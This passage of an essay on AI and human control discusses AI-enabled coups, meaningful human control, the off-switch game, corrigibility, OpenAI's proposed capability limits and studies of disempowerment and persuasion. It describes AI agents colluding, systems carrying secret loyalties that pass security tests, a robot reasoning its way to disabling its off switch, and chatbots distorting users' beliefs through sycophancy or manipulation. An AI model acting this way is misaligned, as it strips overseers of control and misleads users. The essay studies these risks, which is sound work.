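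Other AI systems might do the enforcing. Rost suggests that several superintelligences with different objectives could check one another. This would protect people only if the systems did not combine against them, and the OpenAI agents that worked together in July 2026 are a reason for caution. To control this check, people would also need to be able to direct at least one of the systems.

People can sometimes check an expert without understanding her, as when a patient judges a surgeon by how many of her patients recover. Rost accepts this where the gap in ability is moderate, but argues that a superintelligence could influence the measures by which people judged it. Sparrow (2026), in *Slaves to the algorithms?*, a talk on government by AI, raises a problem that does not depend on superintelligence: citizens often cannot contest a decision if nobody can tell them the reasons for it. Better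 tools for examining AI may solve part of this problem, but they would not help if the reasoning were too complex for any human to follow.

Rost takes his tests from democratic and republican theory, which could invite the objection that he chose them so that an AI ruler would fail. He replies that the same tests give mixed results for courts, central banks and the European Union. This is a fair answer to the objection, but someone who cares only about how well people live still has no reason to adopt the tests.

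### Whether unchecked power is unavoidable

If everyone is always subject to unchecked power, avoiding it is a poor reason to reject AI. The political theorist Keith Dowding points out that, whatever a person wants to do, some group of others could always join together to stop her. A lecturer's students, for example, could throw him out of the classroom. Pettit and Christian List answered that a crowd of students is not an agent, because it has no shared plan.

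Thomas Simpson found a problem with this answer. Republicans rely on ordinary citizens to keep governments in check, and citizens can protest in the streets without a shared plan. If an unorganised crowd has enough power to check a state, it also seems to have enough to dominate one person. Kolodny concludes that, on Pettit's account, nobody can escape domination.

Pettit replies that having the power to interfere with someone is different from possibly gaining that power later. Only the first is domination. The second is a risk, which people should worry about in proportion to its probability. For example, hostile racists in a café dominate a newcomer if each knows that the others would back him up. If none of them knows this, they do not yet dominate the newcomer, though they might come to.

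The reply works well for the lecturer, but it is less reassuring for a minority in a democracy, whose hostile neighbours may need only one speech to discover that they agree. Still, domination comes in degrees, and a superintelligence would be an extreme case even if Simpson is right. An AI running in thousands of copies might be able to act at once, whereas neighbours have to find and trust one another first.

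By the same distinction, a steward that voters can still remove poses only a risk of domination, even if it might one day escape their control. If it has already escaped in secret, it dominates them, because on Pettit's account people can be dominated without knowing it.

Other critics object to treating the mere capacity to interfere as domination. Ian Shapiro describes a playground bully who could beat up any smaller child but is known to attack only black children. It seems odd to say that he dominates the white children just as much. Some feminist philosophers complain that Pettit's account makes every caregiver suspect, because a nurse could always push a frail patient down the stairs. Republican theorists can answer that the nurse would go to prison. Defenders of a friendly superintelligence cannot give that answer, because by assumption nobody could punish it.

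### How much welfare non-domination is worth

Suppose the irremovable steward would save 10,000 more lives a year than the removable one. Pettit allows that domination of a choice may always be bad to some extent. On this view other things could still outweigh it, but he does not say how much good that would take.

Some of the harm of domination is a loss of welfare. Sparrow expects people to try to please a superintelligence, live in fear of it and find it harder to make plans. These harms would shrink if everyone knew that the steward applied its rules consistently and could not be swayed by flattery. The objection to being free only by the steward's permission would remain. Readers who do not share that objection will probably see no reason to give up 10,000 lives for it.

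Giving up welfare could also increase domination. Pettit wants the state to support people in need, partly because someone desperate for money may sign a contract that puts her at an employer's mercy. If dismissing the steward led to poverty and weak courts, residents might dominate one another. Luck points out that Pettit wondered in 1997 whether only "god-like" or "machine-like" creatures could sustain the republic he described. A steward that residents could not remove might free them from one another's power while subjecting them all to its own.

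Sparrow's argument is therefore most persuasive where a steward that people could remove would govern nearly as well as one they could not. The worse the removable steward would be by comparison, the more the argument depends on how much a person values freedom for its own sake, or how much she doubts that the unremovable steward will stay good.

### People who hold the AI

The owners are people who know what they can do, so the puzzles about machine wills don't apply to them. Nobody can stop the owners from ending the payments everyone else lives on, so by Pettit's account they dominate everyone else, however generous they are.

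Hamilton sees a milder form of this in social media and online advertising. The companies that run the algorithms can influence what people buy, what they think and how elections go, while users have little "antipower", Pettit's term for the ability to hold the powerful to account. States struggle to give users this ability because the companies operate across borders and innovate faster than regulators can respond. Maas, in *Making Sense of Digital Domination*, extends the worry to AI systems that seem more innocent and on which people's basic liberties increasingly depend. Users can still leave a social network, though they lose something by doing so, whereas people under the owners would have no other economy to join.

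Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) describe in *AI-Enabled Coups* how a small group or even one person could seize this kind of power, including in an established democracy. A president or general who replaced soldiers and officials with AI loyal only to him would no longer have to fear people refusing to take part in a coup.

The loyalty could also be secret. The head of an AI company might build military robots that passed every security test but would obey him when he called on them. If AI systems did most of the work of designing their successors, they could build the same loyalty into them. A third danger is that a few people might have exclusive access to the best AI for designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading the public and hacking, and use it to build up a decisive lead before anyone else caught up.

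None of this requires an AI with goals of its own, and a perfectly obedient AI would make the first route easier. The argument is based on how past coups worked, so it better supports the claim that a barrier would disappear than any estimate of how often someone would take advantage of that.

Davidson and his co-authors want AI companies to set and enforce rules against such misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties, and share their most advanced systems with several parties. They want governments to set principles for their own use of AI, supervise the leading companies more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. With several suppliers, for example, a secret loyalty in one company's AI would not reach the whole army. But some of these measures would have to come from the people whose power they limit, and sharing advanced AI more widely gives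 more people a chance to misuse it.

An AI that refused to take part in a coup would restore some of the protection that disobedient soldiers used to provide, but it would need some discretion to decide which orders were unlawful. Human soldiers may disagree about an order, whereas thousands of copies of one AI would probably all judge it the same way, right or wrong. The danger is smaller if the AI is only allowed to refuse its help. If it is also allowed to remove a leader it considers unlawful, people depend on its judgement about who should govern them.

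## Human control: what it takes for people to be in charge

Formal authority is a recognised right to decide, such as a parliament's right to dismiss its AI steward. Effective control is the ability to make the decision take effect. British monarchs sign every act of parliament, but none has refused since 1708, so signing gives the monarch hardly any say in what becomes law. A minister's adviser with no formal authority can still settle most questions if the minister always takes the advice.

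If an AI steward secretly made itself impossible to override, voters would still have formal authority over it but could not control it. People can also lose control of an AI that works as its designers intended if the person in charge approves whatever it recommends.

### Meaningful human control

Campaigners against autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention, popularised the phrase "meaningful human control". Many governments liked the principle, but engineers did not know what it required of them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, built a definition from the philosophy of moral responsibility. For example, a man with a severe fear of open spaces may be unable to leave his house even to help someone in the street. His own mind keeps him indoors, but he lacks the kind of control that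 would make him responsible, because even a very good reason to go out does not move him. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this idea to people who act through machines, and set two conditions for control.

They call the first condition tracking. The system has to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons, so that it would behave differently if either changed. One image classifier scored well at telling wolves from huskies, but it was detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf photographs it had learned from. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. A good record is therefore weak evidence of tracking if it comes only from situations where the wrong clue gives the right answer.

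The second condition, tracing, is that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands both what it can do and that others may hold her responsible for its effects. If programmers know a weapon's limits but regard its use as the army's business, while commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon, nobody is well placed to prevent a mistake.

Neither condition requires a person to approve each action. Some critics of autonomous weapons insist on a human decision shortly before every attack, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think that legislators or engineers can also exercise control through earlier decisions. If driverless cars cannot deal safely with cyclists, for example, a city can keep the cars under control by giving them separate lanes. Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Dario Amodei,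 Anthropic's chief executive, likewise distinguishes AI that completes a task by itself from AI that governs society.

A system under meaningful human control can still do wrong. A commander might knowingly use a weapon that cannot recognise civilians because he wants to win a battle. The weapon responds to his reasons and he understands what it will do, so it meets both conditions, but the attack is still a crime. The owners could have this kind of control over their AI. The definition requires the system to respond to human reasons, but somebody has to decide whose reasons are relevant. An AI that meets the definition when only its owners' reasons count may fail it when everyone else's count as well.

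### The clerk who approves everything

A clerk in a benefits office is free to reject any recommendation an AI makes, but she approves them all. She handles 240 claims in an eight-hour day, or one every two minutes.

The clerk's record alone does not prove that the AI is out of control, since every recommendation might have been right. Control depends on what would happen if one were wrong or if the rules changed. If parliament extends the benefit to people who care for an elderly parent and the AI starts recommending it for them, the AI is tracking the legislators' reasons, and the clerk adds nothing. But if the AI refuses people from certain streets because earlier officials refused many applicants there, it has made the same kind of mistake as the classifier that detected snow.

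The tracing condition is harder to satisfy in this office. The clerk knows people will blame her for a wrongful refusal, but she doesn't know how the AI reaches its recommendations. The engineers know how it works and assume she will catch its mistakes. Her presence could even make the office less careful if the engineers would have tested the system more thoroughly without her.

There are good reasons to doubt that she would notice an error. Operators of automated systems often have little time, know only part of the situation and may be swayed by how the system presents it, according to *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control*. They also tend to accept the system's proposals passively. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* adds that involving a person guarantees little when a system works at a pace and scale far beyond human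 abilities.

In the experiment by Shi and colleagues, people who saw an AI model's suggestions were right on about a fifth of the questions it got wrong, compared with over a third when they answered unaided. If 5% of the clerk's 240 recommendations are wrong, she faces twelve errors a day. At those rates, she would catch two or three of them if she saw the AI's recommendations first, and four or five if she judged the claims unaided. The participants were not trained clerks, but the difference suggests that she should reach her own view before she sees the AI's, although that would take far more than two minutes a claim.

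The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes systems that assess claims for public benefits as high-risk. Under Article 14, providers must design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, override its output and stop it. The organisation that uses the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. When a system identifies people at a distance, for example by their faces, two people must in most cases separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

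The clerk's office might satisfy much of this on paper with a manual, a training course and a "reject" button. The Act sets no minimum share of errors that an overseer has to catch. The office could measure the clerk's share by planting wrong recommendations among the real ones. If she rejected only 10 of 100 planted errors, she would have little effective control, however good her training.

The hospital doctor is in a better position because she can diagnose patients herself and compare her conclusions with the assistant's. Her control also depends on what the assistant shows her. *Many roads lead to Rome*, an interview study that applies the tracking and tracing conditions to doctors, takes its title from the complaint that AI "only shows me one road". A doctor who sees three possible diagnoses and the evidence for each has more information for making her decision than one who sees a single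 answer and a button to accept it.

### The off-switch game

Someone who notices an error also needs the AI to let her correct it, and many goals would give the AI a reason to resist. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked what would give an AI a reason not to disable its off switch.

In their game, a robot considering an action can act without asking the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The robot's only goal is to do what is good for her, but it isn't sure whether this action is.

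Suppose the robot thinks the action has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to her and a 40% chance of being worth −20. Switching off is worth 0. If she always judges correctly, she will allow the action when it is good and stop it when it is bad:

acting = 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2

deferring = 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

The robot does best to defer to her because it learns something from her decision. If lightning were as likely as she is to switch it off, the robot would learn nothing from being switched off and would have no reason to allow it.

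Now suppose she errs 30% of the time, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring is then worth 0.6 × 0.7 × 10 + 0.4 × 0.3 × (−20) = 1.8, which is still better than the alternatives. But if the robot becomes 95% sure that the action is good, acting is worth 8.5 and deferring to her is worth only 6.35, so by its own calculation it serves her better by disabling the switch.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Acting | Deferring to a perfect judge | Deferring to a judge who errs 30% of the time | Error rate above which deferring stops paying |
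|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 1.8 | 43% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 6.35 | 9.5% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 6.87 | 2% |

However confident the robot is, it never loses by deferring to a perfect judge, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove in general. With a fallible judge, the answer depends on how her mistakes compare with the robot's uncertainty. For a robot whose beliefs about the action's value follow a bell curve with average μ and variance σ², they show that

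gain from deferring = σ² × s − |μ| × c.

Here, s is how sharply the chance that she allows the action rises with its value, and c is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is uncertain and she is good at telling better actions from worse ones. The second term is how much value her interventions would lose if they were random.

Sometimes an AI ought to ignore a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch. This is reasonable for toddlers, but the same formula applies to adults, so the further an AI's judgement exceeds theirs, the stronger the case for denying them an off switch too.

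The robot may also be wrong about how much it knows. If it is 95% confident and the true chance is 60%, acting is really worth −2 and deferring 1.8, but the robot disables the switch just when she needs it. Designers cannot solve this by making the robot doubt everything, because a robot with no idea what people want is of little use. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the usefulness lost through extra doubt also grows with the number of actions the robot can choose from, which would be a problem for using this approach in government.

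### Why deference fades

An AI's uncertainty about what people want tends to shrink as it learns. In the game, the robot can learn what the human wants only by letting her decide. The paper acknowledges that a robot with other sources of information might disable its off switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself.

MIRI turned this into a general objection, which it calls the problem of fully updated deference. Once an AI has learned all it can from observing people, it has nothing more to gain by waiting for their approval. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the problem with an AI that is built to satisfy human preferences and plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. The AI has no doubts about the paperclips and would welcome correction only about the colour, which it is unsure of.

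If an AI learned people's values correctly, letting it act on them would not harm people's welfare. The difficulty is in learning them correctly. The AI must start out treating the right answer as possible, or no amount of evidence will lead it there. Even if the learning succeeded, people would then live under an AI that no longer accepted correction, like the residents under the irremovable steward.

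Corrigibility is meant to work without relying on the AI's doubts. MIRI's *New paper* (2014) calls an AI corrigible if it "cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention". The AI does not have to agree that the correction is an improvement. A corrigible robot that was 95% sure of its action would still wait for the fallible judge, even though it estimates that it would lose 2.15 points by waiting.

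There are at least three reasons to want people to be able to change an AI's goals, as *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) explains. Developers may choose the wrong goal, for instance by rewarding answers that users approve of, which can produce an AI that flatters them. The AI may learn the wrong lesson from its training and apply it in unfamiliar situations. Or the developers may get everything right and later change their minds, perhaps because the AI has helped moral philosophers make progress. The last reason applies even to a perfectly built AI, since people's values in fifty years may differ from the ones it started with.

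Such an AI is hard to build. Suppose finishing a task scores 10 points. If being switched off scores 0, the AI has a reason to block the switch. If shutdown scores 20, the AI has a reason to press the switch itself or alarm someone into pressing it. If shutdown scores exactly what the AI expects from carrying on, it has no reason to block or press the switch, but also no reason to repair a broken one. Soares and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, wanted an AI that had no incentive to prevent or cause its own shutdown and would pass this behaviour on to any system it built. None of the proposals they examined met all their requirements, and *Corrigibility Transformation* reports little progress in the decade that followed.

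Accepting correction is different from obeying every order. A corrigible AI could refuse to help with a coup and still let people switch it off for refusing. But the definition of corrigibility refers to the AI's creators, so an AI that accepts correction only from the company that made and owns it could be perfectly corrigible even though voters can't remove it. A working off switch gives effective control to whoever can use it, and laws and institutions have to ensure that the right people can.

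### Taking power back in practice

Revocability is the practical ability to take back a power that one has delegated. It requires more than an AI system that stops when told to, because people may never give the order, or chaos may follow if they do. People have to notice that something is wrong, understand it, agree to act, and manage without the system while they replace it.

Suppose the removable steward starts paying rural pensioners 3% too little. No pensioner can tell this from her own payment, and the steward compiles the national statistics. If a journalist finds the gap, it might be an error, a new reading of the law or a fair adjustment for lower rents. Most voters live in cities and may be content with the savings. If they do dismiss the steward, officials will have to pay ten million pensions on the first of the month, and after years without practice they may no longer be able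 to.

If people fail at any one step, the steward stays in place. If they had a 90% chance of getting through each of the first three steps but only a 10% chance of managing without the system, they would succeed about 7% of the time. Perfect monitoring, perfect explanations and complete agreement would raise that only to 10%. Trained officials and working alternatives would raise the odds far more, although they are expensive and look wasteful while the steward behaves well.

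In comments that Castro quotes, the historian Yuval Noah Harari worries most that in five, ten or twenty years "all humans will just have no idea what is happening anymore", because the systems that run finance, politics and science will have become too complicated. Most people already understand little about finance, and democracies cope because citizens can turn to experts who disagree with one another in public. Harari fears that the experts would not understand these systems either. He gives no evidence for his dates, but the mechanism is plausible. Such a loss of understanding would hamper people at the first two steps, since nobody can tell a fault from a clever policy without some idea of what the system is doing.

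Some of these obstacles are easier to remove before a system takes over than afterwards. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a pilot who has to check, before relying on an aircraft's automatic systems, whether they will let him do what he ought to do in an emergency. If he could have checked and did not, he may be responsible for a crash he could not prevent when it happened. A parliament that installs a steward has a similar duty to find out whether it could remove the steward. It might divide the work among several systems so that officials could replace one at a time, or make the steward's authority expire every four years unless parliament renews it. With an expiry date, deadlock in parliament would end the arrangement instead of prolonging it. But if the country cannot manage without the steward, parliament will renew its authority every time.

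### OpenAI's two principles

As the gap between people's abilities and AI's grows, people find it harder to notice and understand a problem. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed limiting that gap in *People must remain in control of the future*, by its chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman. The paper starts from the belief that AI should maximise human empowerment and leave people in control of the future. According to Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title, it proposes two principles. There should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and developers should have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before they pass each capability threshold.

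Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that these limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. The test for the first threshold should be whether people can still monitor what models do. OpenAI says it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future.

The first principle does not assume that the AI has bad goals. Altman and Brockman write that even with a perfectly aligned AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). This is close to the republican objection to a steward who cannot be removed. It also agrees with OpenAI's 2023 statement that people "won't be able to reliably supervise AI systems much smarter than us", which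 MIRI's *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* uses against the company.

A limit needs a unit of measurement, and OpenAI suggests perplexity. Language models are first pretrained to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a huge body of text. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. A model that always gave the correct next token a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4, the same as guessing at random among four options. OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, scored about 0.99 on OpenAI's own source code, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026). If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, that is a perplexity of about 2.7.

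OpenAI's chief scientist argues for perplexity as a measure of intelligence in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He thinks the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from learning to predict, so he favors tracking progress in prediction. A METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Zvi, 2026) thinks perplexity is a much better basis for limits than the amount of computing, because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same computers.

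Zvi welcomes the publication but points out that perplexity captures only pretraining, which he considers at most half of the picture. On OpenAI's graph, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, although GPT-5.2 came almost three years later and was far more capable. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from training after pretraining and from models that reason before they answer. A limit set at GPT-4's perplexity would have allowed almost all of that progress. Scores from different companies are also hard to compare, because their models divide text into tokens differently and learn from different data. Faisal notes that outsiders cannot check OpenAI's figures, because the test text is OpenAI's private code.

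The measure also doesn't match the principle, which concerns AI's abilities relative to people's. A better score at predicting source code does not show how far a model has moved beyond the people who have to monitor it. In Zvi's post, Eliezer Yudkowsky remarks that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which score. Perplexity could still serve as an alarm. If a new model's perplexity fell below an agreed level, the developer would have to stop and test directly whether people could still follow what the model was doing. OpenAI does want to use perplexity alongside other evaluations.

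Downes dismisses the two principles as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. He is mostly right about them as they stand, because the post does not specify where the first limit is, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that ignored it. Pachocki had been more specific in September, when he called for mandatory standards enforced by auditors, governments or international bodies, according to Mink's *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for an AI slowdown*. A rule that blocks each step until the developer has demonstrated its safeguards would still be a real limit, but only if someone other than the developer judged the demonstration.

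An AI company that restrains itself can lose ground to its competitors. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, sarcastically suggests that the head of OpenAI might be able to slow AI down. OpenAI says it paused work on its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost", and Anthropic has put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. These pauses show that a company can slow down alone for a matter of weeks. Zvi, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, thinks that AI could in theory remain a tool under human control, but that competitive pressure makes this almost impossible without measures that nobody involved will like.

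Even if strictly enforced, the principles would not protect people living under the AI's owners. The owners could keep their AI within every limit, monitor it closely and demonstrate excellent safeguards at each threshold, and still hold power over those people.

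## Personal autonomy when people rely on AI

Personal autonomy is the capacity to form and act on one's own values and judgements. Someone who asks a chatbot what to do about everything may end up living by its judgement instead of her own, even though she is free to close it at any time. *Human autonomy in the age of artificial intelligence* (Prunkl, 2023) divides autonomy into authenticity and agency. Authenticity means that a person's beliefs, values and reasons are her own and do not come from manipulation or distortion. Agency means that she can act on them, which requires options that make a practical difference to her life.

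A person can have agency without authenticity, or the reverse. If someone tricks a worker into despising her profession, she may still be free to leave it, so she has agency without authenticity. Another worker knows exactly what she wants, but a biased screening program rejects all her applications, so she has authenticity and little agency. Prunkl thinks this distinction explains why policy documents recommend such different measures in the name of autonomy. Rules against online manipulation, for example, would help the first worker but not the second.

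### Help, persuasion, manipulation and paternalism

Suppose a teacher asks an AI whether to leave her job. The AI can help her by working out that her savings would last seven months, pointing out that her pension improves if she stays until August, and asking what she would miss. It can also try to persuade her by openly arguing that she should go and giving reasons she can check. This may change her mind, but the decision is as much her own as if a colleague had persuaded her.

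Prunkl describes manipulation as an often covert influence that targets and exploits weak points in how people make decisions. The AI might have learned that the teacher is most despondent on Sunday evenings and bring up resignation then. Even if leaving would be good for her, she would be acting on a mood that the AI had chosen to exploit.

Paternalism is well-meant interference against a person's will. Suppose the teacher decides to resign, and the AI interferes because it expects her to regret the decision. Refusing to send her resignation letter limits her agency. Leaving the best vacancies out of her search results also distorts her beliefs about what she could do instead.

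All of these could end in the same resignation, so an observer cannot tell them apart by what the teacher does. Prunkl borrows a test from the philosopher John Christman, who counts a decision as authentic if the person would not feel alienated from it after reflecting on it critically. Researchers would therefore have to ask users whether they stand by their decisions. But the test can fail if the AI has convinced the teacher that her headmaster is plotting against her, because she will reflect with that belief in mind and may endorse her resignation wholeheartedly.

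### Evidence from real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for such effects in 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chatbot. Two of the four researchers are at Anthropic, and the other two, Douglas and Duvenaud, also worked on "Gradual Disempowerment".

Under one definition, a person is "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not true to her own values, or her actions do not fit those values. This is much narrower than losing influence over society. Even a prisoner can be empowered in this sense if he understands his situation and acts from his own values.

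The researchers could rarely tell a user's values from a transcript, so they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. The teacher's conversation would have potential for reality distortion if the AI confirmed her unfounded suspicions about the headmaster, for value judgement distortion if she asked whether leaving was selfish and treated the answer as final, and for action distortion if she let the AI script every step, including the letter and what to tell her husband. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and another rated the rest from "none" to "severe". More than 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's, which is a lenient standard on a four-level scale.

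Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300, and severe potential of the other two kinds was rarer. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1% of those on software development, which made up about 40% of use.

Signs of actual harm were rarer still. The researchers found that users had adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and seemed to regret actions they had taken in 0.018%. Some users had sent messages that the AI drafted and then complained that "it wasn't me". These figures are probably too low, since people who regret taking a chatbot's advice may never go back to tell it. If a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, a rate of 0.076% would still amount to 76,000 conversations.

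The AI distorted users' beliefs more often by agreeing too readily, for instance with users who believed they were under surveillance, than by inventing things, which it seldom did. Users tended to ask for the verdicts and scripts they received, and few pushed back. Most people in these conversations gave up their judgement willingly, so protecting them from unwanted influence is less likely to solve the problem.

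Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common over that period, particularly after May 2025. The researchers could not determine why. Anthropic had released new models, but different people may also have started leaving ratings, or users may have become more willing to confide in the AI.

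Users rated conversations with disempowering potential more favourably than average. Ratings were also above average when users had come to believe something false, but below average when they had acted on the AI's advice and showed regret. A thumbs up takes much less thought than the critical reflection Prunkl asks for. Still, the result suggests that people often do not notice when an AI has distorted their beliefs, and reflection alone may not reveal it.

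### Testing whether models support people's agency

Real conversations differ from one model to another because different people use them. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) instead tested 25 models on the same 3,000 invented messages, 500 for each of six behaviours. OpenAI's o3 model scored the replies by deducting points for specified faults.

| Behaviour | What the user does in the test | Average score |
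|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Asks for something but leaves out crucial information | 24.2% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Puts an unusual value, such as a love of palindromes, ahead of money | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Writes a paragraph containing one false claim | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Asks the model to make a major life decision and promises to act on the answer | 39.2% |
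| Encourage learning | Asks for guidance on a problem without being told the answer | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Proposes that the model become, say, a boyfriend or financial adviser | 33.0% |

The teacher's question falls under important decisions, a category that Sturgeon and colleagues illustrate with quitting a job. The typical reply expressed hesitation but still recommended a course of action. In this category, Anthropic's models averaged 59.5% and those of xAI, Elon Musk's company, averaged 17.8%. But Anthropic's models scored lowest on respecting unusual values, at 25.1%, compared with 52.0% for xAI's. A model that readily questions what users want may protect them from a rash decision but also talk them out of values they really hold.

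Newer models sometimes scored worse. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 models scored about 90% on maintaining social boundaries, but the later Claude 4 Sonnet scored 12.7%.

The scores depend on a particular view of what supports agency. A model that declines to tell the teacher what to do scores well, even if she has thought about the decision for months and wants a frank second opinion. Sturgeon and colleagues accept that such choices are disputable and warn developers against treating the scores as a target. When 468 people rated some of the replies, they agreed with one another less than o3 agreed with their average, so there was no settled human standard to compare o3 with. Each test was also a single message in English, so the tests cannot show dependence that builds over months.

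In a newer test, Sharma and colleagues studied preference models, which developers often use in training to predict which of several replies people would prefer. The researchers wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering answers, generated 32 replies to each, and had an Anthropic preference model choose among them. Its choices were about as disempowering as the replies as a whole, so training with that model would not make the problem much worse on these prompts, but it would not correct it either.

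### Whether people lose skills

Prunkl lists loss of competence among the threats to agency, because people who routinely hand over decisions may become less able to make them. In the first of the four cases, the hospital doctor is assumed to keep her skill in diagnosis. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) gives some reason to question that assumption.

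Researchers studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres who examine the bowel with a camera. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI that marks possible growths on the screen, and used it only on certain days. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

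The difference remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex, but other things had changed too. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They carried out 1,382 of these examinations in the second period, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the first. Busier doctors or healthier patients could also explain a lower rate. Even with AI, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than they had found without it in the first period. Either the AI made up for only part of a loss of skill, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find.

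Three months is also a short time for doctors with an average of nearly 28 years' experience to lose a skill. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that relying on AI made them less motivated and less focused, which may be easier to reverse than forgetting how to do the job.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence that doctors' unaided performance declines after they use AI. In contrast to the Polish result, doctors at a single centre maintained their detection performance over three years and more than 4,700 matched colonoscopies, with no evidence of deskilling. The Polish result is best treated as a warning that needs testing in a proper trial.

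Students who rely on AI may never acquire a skill. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised experiment that tested this, which is stronger evidence of cause than a before-and-after comparison. The experiment involved nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. The students had four 90-minute mathematics sessions, and some could use a chatbot while practising.

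KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that students with ordinary ChatGPT solved 48% more practice problems than students working alone, but scored 17% lower on a later test. A third group used a version that gave hints and withheld the answers. They solved 127% more practice problems than students working alone, but scored no better or worse than them on the test.

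This was one subject at one school, and the students may have had little practice in learning with AI. *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, a more recent working paper from June 2026, raises the same concern. FutureEd describes it as part of a growing body of evidence that students use AI to skip the mental effort that leads to learning.

### How persuasive AI is

A teacher who keeps her skills could still be talked into the wrong decision. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had 6,923 people chat with either an AI or a human persuader, without telling them which. In most of the experiments, the persuader tried to raise the person's agreement with a British policy proposal. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics and prepared for about eight hours each. AI still moved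 people 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale.

AI also did better than professional fundraisers when money was at stake. People could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, and AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, compared with 6.6 pence for the fundraisers.

AI's advantage over the debaters seems to come from volume. AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 and took about a minute and a half. When limited to human speed and length, AI did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Without the limits, it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, and people mostly could not tell them apart.

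The AI made 37 claims in a conversation of about 14 minutes, which blurs the line between persuasion and manipulation. It gave its reasons openly, but nobody can check that many claims in that time. A persuader that relies on this exploits a limit on people's attention, which fits Prunkl's description of manipulation even if the persuader never plays on anyone's fears.

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) found a far smaller effect in more ordinary use. They built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used an unmodified chatbot and then had a single openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

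Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted participants' views by 0.034 standard deviations, which is barely distinguishable from zero, while a single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. In a vote among the participants on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the covert persuasion would have changed the result by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by about 21 points.

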